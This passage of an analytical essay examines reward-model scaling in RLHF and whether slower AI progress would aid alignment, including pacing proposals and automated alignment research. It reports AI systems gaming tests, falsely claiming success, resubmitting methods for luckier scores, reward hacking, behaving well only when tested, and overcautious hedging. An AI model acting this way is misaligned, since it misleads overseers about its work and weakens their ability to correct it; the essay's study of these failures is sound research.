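|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| 4 answers per prompt | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 answers per prompt | 53.0 | 53.6 |

With four answers per prompt, the larger reward model added 1.2 points. Quadrupling the number of answers added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and almost nothing with the larger one.

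More training helped even less. The team had over 200,000 prompts, and scores from the reward model rose throughout training, but results on most reasoning tests improved quickly and then levelled off. Larger language models also gained less from this training. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 per cent for the smallest language model to 1.9 per cent for the largest. Gao's team had seen the same pattern when comparing two model sizes, though the larger model did not overoptimize any sooner.

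Data for the reward model was the most promising input. On maths, the reward model's ability to pick out good solutions rose almost linearly as the team added new questions. For a dataset of a given size, having more questions helped more than having more solutions per question.

Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF scales less well than pretraining. Their experiments do show shrinking gains, but these are weaker evidence for that comparison than they seem. The team did not fit a curve against FLOP that could be compared with Chinchilla's law. Larger models also start with higher scores, so they have less room to improve, and the largest one often learned from a reward model much smaller than itself. Returns might have shrunk less if the two models had grown together.

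Reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems has since used far more compute and continued to improve models, so reinforcement learning itself was probably not the obstacle. Hou's team suspected errors in the reward model, and one of their results supports this. On AlignBench, a test of general preferences from which they had removed the maths and reasoning questions, the smaller reward model gave better results than the larger one, and sampling 16 answers per prompt lowered performance. They suggest that the larger reward model had fitted the noise in people's choices.

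Prompts also vary in quality. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training on 20 or 50 per cent of the newly collected data instead of 10 per cent produced a worse model. The paper attributes this to a scarcity of good prompts, which means that a developer who uses more prompts ends up including less useful ones.

### Which preferences improve with scale?

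The experiments so far used at most a few hundred thousand comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected 15 million from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by pairing answers that had received different numbers of votes. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on judgements from elsewhere. The results depended on what the test asked for:

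- Some tests contain flawed answers that look good, with planted errors or polished writing that misses the question. On these, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of data for models of every size.
- Other tests ask which answer is correct, for example in maths or programming. The smallest model did not improve on any of them, the 7-billion model improved on a few, and the largest improved on all.
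- On tests of subjective preference, more data soon stopped helping, and in some cases the loss rose. The 72-billion model did no better than the 7-billion one.

Wang and colleagues think style strongly affects the subjective results. Early in training, the reward model picked the preferred answer 82 per cent of the time when it was longer, but only 57 per cent of the time when it was shorter. With more data, the model got better at recognising good short answers and relied less on length. The AI judge and many of the users who supplied the subjective labels seem to like long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that favours such answers less also agrees with them less.

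A statistical correction for length and formatting supports part of this account. After the correction, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter model on most of the subjective tests, but additional data still brought no improvement. The correction changed very little on the only test set labelled by trained experts, so style can't be why the loss stopped falling there. Voters on a technical forum may want different things from other people, in which case more of their votes would not help.

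Training on more relevant judgements helps, though not by much. Wang's team also fine-tuned reward models on comparisons made for AI assistants. Their weakest combination was a 7-billion-parameter model with 7,000 of these comparisons and no forum data, and their strongest was a 72-billion-parameter model with 800,000 comparisons on top of the 15 million forum pairs. From the weakest to the strongest, accuracy at predicting ordinary chatbot users' choices rose from 63 to 69 per cent, where guessing gives 50, and accuracy at recognising the correct answer to a maths problem rose from 71 to 83 per cent.

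### Judges that reason before they score

A developer can also use more compute for each judgement. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) has the reward model write several critiques, uses a program to extract a score from each, and combines the scores. *RM-R1* (2025) trains a reward model to reason at length. Its average accuracy on three standard tests clearly improved as its token budget rose in steps from 512 to 8,192 in both training and use.

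But higher accuracy on a test doesn't guarantee better training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason with judges that answer directly, using both to train models to write stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes for stories, supplied the labels and rated the results. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of pairs it had not seen.

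The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the direct judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet the direct judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. When judge and writer both had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained by the direct judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961. The one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by the end of training, another case of overoptimization. Some earlier checkpoints of the reasoning judges produced better writers than the final, more accurate versions.

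This doesn't prove that reasoning makes judges worse at training writers, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, and the method could be responsible instead. The gold model also answers directly, so it may share biases with the direct judges. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. The effect of judge size was clearer, as larger direct judges trained better writers even when the judge was already bigger than the writer.

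The experiment does show why a fixed test can mislead. As training changes the writer, the judge has to compare stories that differ more and more from those in the test. Its usefulness then depends on whether it makes errors that the writer can exploit.

### Where compute stops helping

Disagreement among judges limits how accurate a reward model can be, much as irreducible loss limits improvement in pretraining. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. If every comparison were equally contested, 84 per cent of judges would take the majority side each time, and a perfect reward model could predict 84 per cent of individual choices. If some comparisons were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses, it could predict only 72.6 per cent. The real limit lies between the two. OpenAI's reward models already predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by the contractors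 whose judgements they had learned from, so a much larger model could gain at most about 11 percentage points.

Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. A more accurate reward model would have learned the contractors' preference for caution more closely. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, because the judges could see only how it looked. Their formula doesn't measure such errors, because they treat the gold model as correct by definition.

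New judgements can correct some of a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao's formula for reinforcement learning implies that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β · d · log k to true quality. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. Each round needs new judgements of the latest model's answers. More rounds don't correct the errors behind α or mistakes that the judges would repeat.

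More capable models still need a sound reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two reward designs for models that work with images as well as text. With the worse design, the reward signal pointed the wrong way on average, even for the largest model. With the better design, which took account of the correct answer, a model with 32 billion parameters and clean data still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9 per cent. Scale and better rewards each reduced reward hacking, and they worked best together.

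The benefit of more compute therefore depends on the kind of judgement. Where an answer is right or wrong, a larger judge model has more knowledge and detects more errors, so compute improves both the judgements and the reward model's ability to reproduce them. More compute can also allow more AI judgements and reward models that withstand harder optimisation, though with the slow returns that Gao and Aouad measured. Where people disagree, or can't tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, a developer has to decide whose judgement to follow and give the judges better ways to check answers. More compute doesn't settle whose judgement to follow, and if the developer chooses badly, a larger reward model will reproduce that choice more accurately.

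## Would slower returns help or hinder alignment?

Slower returns to compute would probably slow alignment research, because AI judges and research assistants would improve more slowly. But each generation of models would probably be better aligned than it would otherwise have been, because people would have longer to study each model before a more capable one arrived. The main danger is that whatever slows capability gains could also take money and compute away from alignment.

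### What alignment would lose

Developers build reward models and AI judges out of base models, so slower progress in pretraining would hold back the judges. Gao's and Wang's teams found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation and are better at recognising correct answers. But slower returns would also hold back the models they assess, so the judges wouldn't necessarily fall further behind. Developers can also use a judge larger than the model they are training, which still helped in Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments.

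If developers trained fewer new base models, they would have fewer chances to start again without the unwanted behaviour that an old model learned from its data. However, OpenAI's record suggests that developers can also correct a model's behaviour in post-training. The base models behind GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, yet post-training turned them into very different products.

Competition for compute is harder to assess, because companies rarely publish how much they give to alignment. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Some alignment experiments need very little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to correct ten faults in small models. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault, each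 with about half an hour of training on one GPU. The training took about 750 GPU-hours in total, less than 0.03 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. This total excludes the compute for running the agents and scoring the results.

Harder experiments could require far more compute. If each of those 1,500 tests had needed two days on 64 GPUs, they would have used 4.6 million GPU-hours in total, more than V3's entire training. Alignment researchers would then be competing for compute with the teams that train new models.

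### What alignment would gain

If a developer collects new human judgements every month, a model generation that lasts a year allows twelve rounds of feedback, compared with six for one that lasts half a year. By the formula of Gao and colleagues, going from six rounds to twelve helps as much as going from one to two. The benefit depends on the collection of human judgements being the bottleneck, since a developer that could collect them every fortnight would get twelve rounds in six months.

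Time matters more for finding rare failures. Suppose an agent does something dangerous on one task in 1,000, and each task takes two days. A developer needs to run about 3,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That takes 60 days with 100 agents running at a time and six days with 1,000, so extra time helps developers with little compute the most.

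Anthropic's chief executive argues that more time would now help alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for testing, running AI development more carefully, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

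Anthropic has since delayed pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is evidence that a company can use extra time productively, but the issues were not in the behaviour of its models. Outsiders also can't tell how much the delay added without knowing how many issues Anthropic would have fixed anyway.

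A slowdown could also narrow the gap in capability between a model and those judging it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. The hope is that the old model will be able to help align the new one if the new one is only a little more capable. Slower returns make the steps between models smaller only if developers keep releasing them at the same intervals. A developer that waits until its next model is clearly better takes as big a step as before, but has longer to prepare for it. Slower returns can therefore bring smaller steps or more time between them, but not the full benefit of both.

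### A simple model of the gap

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Capability is a score on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The level of alignment is the score of the most capable AI system that developers could reliably align, though nobody can measure it. The gap is capability minus alignment, in points.

Let capability grow by g points a year and alignment by a + kg, where

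- a is the progress in alignment that doesn't depend on better models, such as people's own ideas and experiments;
- k is the number of points that alignment gains from each extra point of capability, for example through better AI judges and researchers.

The gap then grows by

g − (a + kg) = (1 − k)g − a

Suppose a is 2 and capability growth falls from 12 points a year to 6.

| k | Capability growth | Alignment growth | Yearly change in the gap |
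|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 1.25 | 12 | 17 | −5 |
| 1.25 | 6 | 9.5 | −3.5 |

In all four rows, alignment improves more slowly when capability does. If k is 0.5, the slowdown still helps, because the gap grows by 1 point a year instead of 4. The gap would shrink if capability growth fell below a/(1 − k), or 4 points a year. If k is 1.25, better models help alignment more than they add to the problem, so a slowdown makes the gap close more slowly.

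That compares the two cases after the same amount of time. If the danger depends on how capable models are, it makes more sense to compare the cases at the same level of capability. A rise of 12 points takes one year at the old pace and two at the new one. With k at 0.5, the gap grows by 4 points in the fast case and 2 in the slow one. With k at 1.25, it shrinks by 5 points in the fast case and 7 in the slow one. The slowdown leaves the gap 2 points smaller for either value of k, because people contribute 2 points a year and have an extra year to do so.

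On this comparison, slower growth helps for any k, as long as a falls by a smaller proportion than g. If a halves along with g, perhaps because investors lose interest and budgets shrink, the benefit disappears. The comparison by date still matters for models already in use, because if k is above 1, their users would wait longer for better-aligned replacements.

The same arithmetic applies to a speed-up, which METR found at Anthropic. If capability growth doubles from 12 to 24 points a year while a stays at 2 and k at 0.5, the gap grows by 10 points a year instead of 4.

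### AI systems as alignment researchers

If AI systems can do alignment research, k could be large. The experiment by Chen and colleagues, two of whom have ties to Anthropic, is some of the best evidence that AI systems can do part of this research. It covered ten faults, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), in models with between two and seven billion parameters.

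For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The program disqualified methods that significantly lowered the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

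For each of three to five tests, the team measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed. The main score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent could not do well by neglecting one test. Closing 90, 90 and 1 per cent of the gap gives a score of 20 per cent, where an ordinary average would give 60.

For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents trained against only one test, their gains didn't carry over to other tests, so the quality of the work depended on having several good ones.

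The team also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each up to eight hours. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the results, which the people could not do, and because the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy measurements.

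A further test, in which an AI system worked on aligning a slightly stronger one, is closer to what developers would need. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the capability index, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some of that training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success. The two-point gap between the models is also only two months of progress at 12 points a year, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a larger gap.

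The team caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported method, though an agent that tried harder to cheat might have been more difficult to catch.

The experiment suggests that k is above zero for faults that developers can already measure. It doesn't give a value for k, because the same model acted as the researcher in all the main experiments. A first step towards estimating k would be to repeat them with older and newer models and compare how much each achieves in the same time.

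### Why alignment may still fall behind

Those half-hour training runs let the agents try hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that studying them could take many long runs. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

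Jakub Pachocki writes in his essay for OpenAI that AI could bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He thinks AI will also contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough for developers to take full advantage of the faster progress in pretraining. Alignment would then fall behind, which in the model above means that a + kg is smaller than g. This requires k to be below 1, unless a is negative.

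Pachocki also expects today's main auditing methods to get worse as models become better at recognising tests and training. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over, so passing it becomes weaker evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere. That would reduce k, because each gain in capability would make existing audits less reliable. If this damage outweighed the help from AI researchers, k would be negative. These are judgements rather than measurements, although Pachocki has seen models that outsiders haven't.

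Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment research may be harder to automate than capability research. Capability researchers can train a model, run a benchmark and try again, but alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it causes a disaster. They rely instead on substitutes such as honesty tests. People then have to judge from the results how a model will behave in the world, and they may all make the same mistake.

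Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three tests each have a 10 per cent chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three pass it is 0.1 per cent. If all three have the same blind spot, it could be as high as 10 per cent. AI researchers with the same training are especially likely to share blind spots, so a developer that treated their findings as independent would be far too confident.

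AI systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. People can usually catch such errors today, but if later ones escape notice, developers will overestimate both alignment and k. Extra time won't necessarily expose these errors, since a developer may release a misaligned model before anyone finds them.

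This argument and the limits of Chen's experiment make k more likely to be below 1 for failures that are hard to measure, though the argument doesn't give a number for k. For well-measured failures such as sycophancy, k could be above 1 for a while, because AI researchers are cheap and the tests already exist.

### If only pretraining slows

Base models might stall while reinforcement learning continues to improve the products built on them, much as happened at OpenAI before 2026.

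If most new abilities came from reinforcement learning, one clear advantage for alignment would be that developers would have a better idea of what to test for, because they would have chosen the training tasks. Pachocki describes pretraining as the source of abilities that are hard to predict, and post-training as a way to draw out particular ones. Ord's suggestion that reinforcement learning gives models deep but narrow skills also supports this conclusion.

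But reinforcement learning also rewards whatever passes the check, including cheating that the check misses. If only pretraining slowed, reinforcement learning would keep improving models at coding and maths. Judges of tact or honesty would gain less from it, and would no longer gain from better base models. In the illustrative model, g would stay high while k fell, so the gap would grow faster. A slowdown in pretraining alone could therefore be worse for alignment than a general slowdown, unless developers found ways to improve judges through post-training.

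### Slowing down on purpose

Falling returns would affect both capability and alignment, regardless of which was more urgent. But a developer that chooses to slow down can protect its alignment work, lowering g without lowering a in the illustrative model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a critical news article, says that Anthropic now bars new frontier models from research on future models for 14 days but exempts safety work. Reuters' account in The Straits Times doesn't mention an exemption, though it describes the wait as applying to capabilities work.

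A voluntary slowdown also has weaknesses that falling returns don't. It binds only the developers who accept it, whereas falling returns would affect every developer that relied on the same methods. It can also end abruptly. If developers postpone large training runs while their chips and methods keep improving, the first run afterwards could produce a very large jump in capability, as gw thinks happened to OpenAI by accident in 2026. Such a jump would undermine the plan to have each generation help align a slightly stronger one.

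Pachocki proposes common limits based on log-perplexity (another name for the loss) and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and a new limit would then follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

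### Is perplexity the right measure?

A limit on loss has advantages over a limit on compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a fixed limit on training compute still allows effective compute to grow 27-fold in three years, while a limit on loss accounts for better methods. A METR employee writing as Tenobrus, whom thezvi quotes, prefers a limit on loss for this reason. Developers could also use scaling laws to estimate before a large run whether its loss was likely to cross the limit.

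The most serious objection is that loss doesn't capture the gains from post-training. Suppose the industry had agreed in 2023 not to build models with a loss below 0.90 on OpenAI's code. The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index. It would also have given developers a reason to move more compute into reinforcement learning, which could widen the alignment gap. Pachocki acknowledges that loss omits post-training, which is presumably one reason he also wants other measurements.

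It is also hard to tell how soon developers would reach a limit. A limit at a loss of 0.70 would be a natural choice, since that is about where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities. With an exponent of 0.15, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 6 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.50, but about 190 times if it is 0.65. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, developers would reach the limit in about eight months in the first case and almost two years in the second.

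Hindustan Times points out that companies train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that developers of open-weight models might not accept a shared limit. Reporting loss per byte wouldn't solve either problem. A limit would also give companies a reason to do badly on the test. A developer could leave some code out of its training data to keep its model's loss on code above the limit, while the model improved at everything else. Inspectors would need to see the training data or test each model on texts the developer hadn't chosen.

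### Waiting periods and outside checks

Amodei's proposals rely less on a single number. In his September essay, he calls for independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an international agreement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would add risk assessments, testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models.

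The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help develop its successors. If a developer finished a model every 120 days and all progress stopped during the wait, Anthropic's current 14-day wait would slow the developer by 10 per cent, and a 90-day wait by 43 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working. Unlike a limit on loss, a waiting period covers models that improve through post-training, and outsiders can check it without agreeing on how to measure intelligence.

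Evaluators would need enough access to do their work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Governments may not cooperate either. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. But Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams.

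Competition limits what one company can do alone. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which means even a six-week delay puts a company at a real disadvantage. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, just before Anthropic announced its delay.
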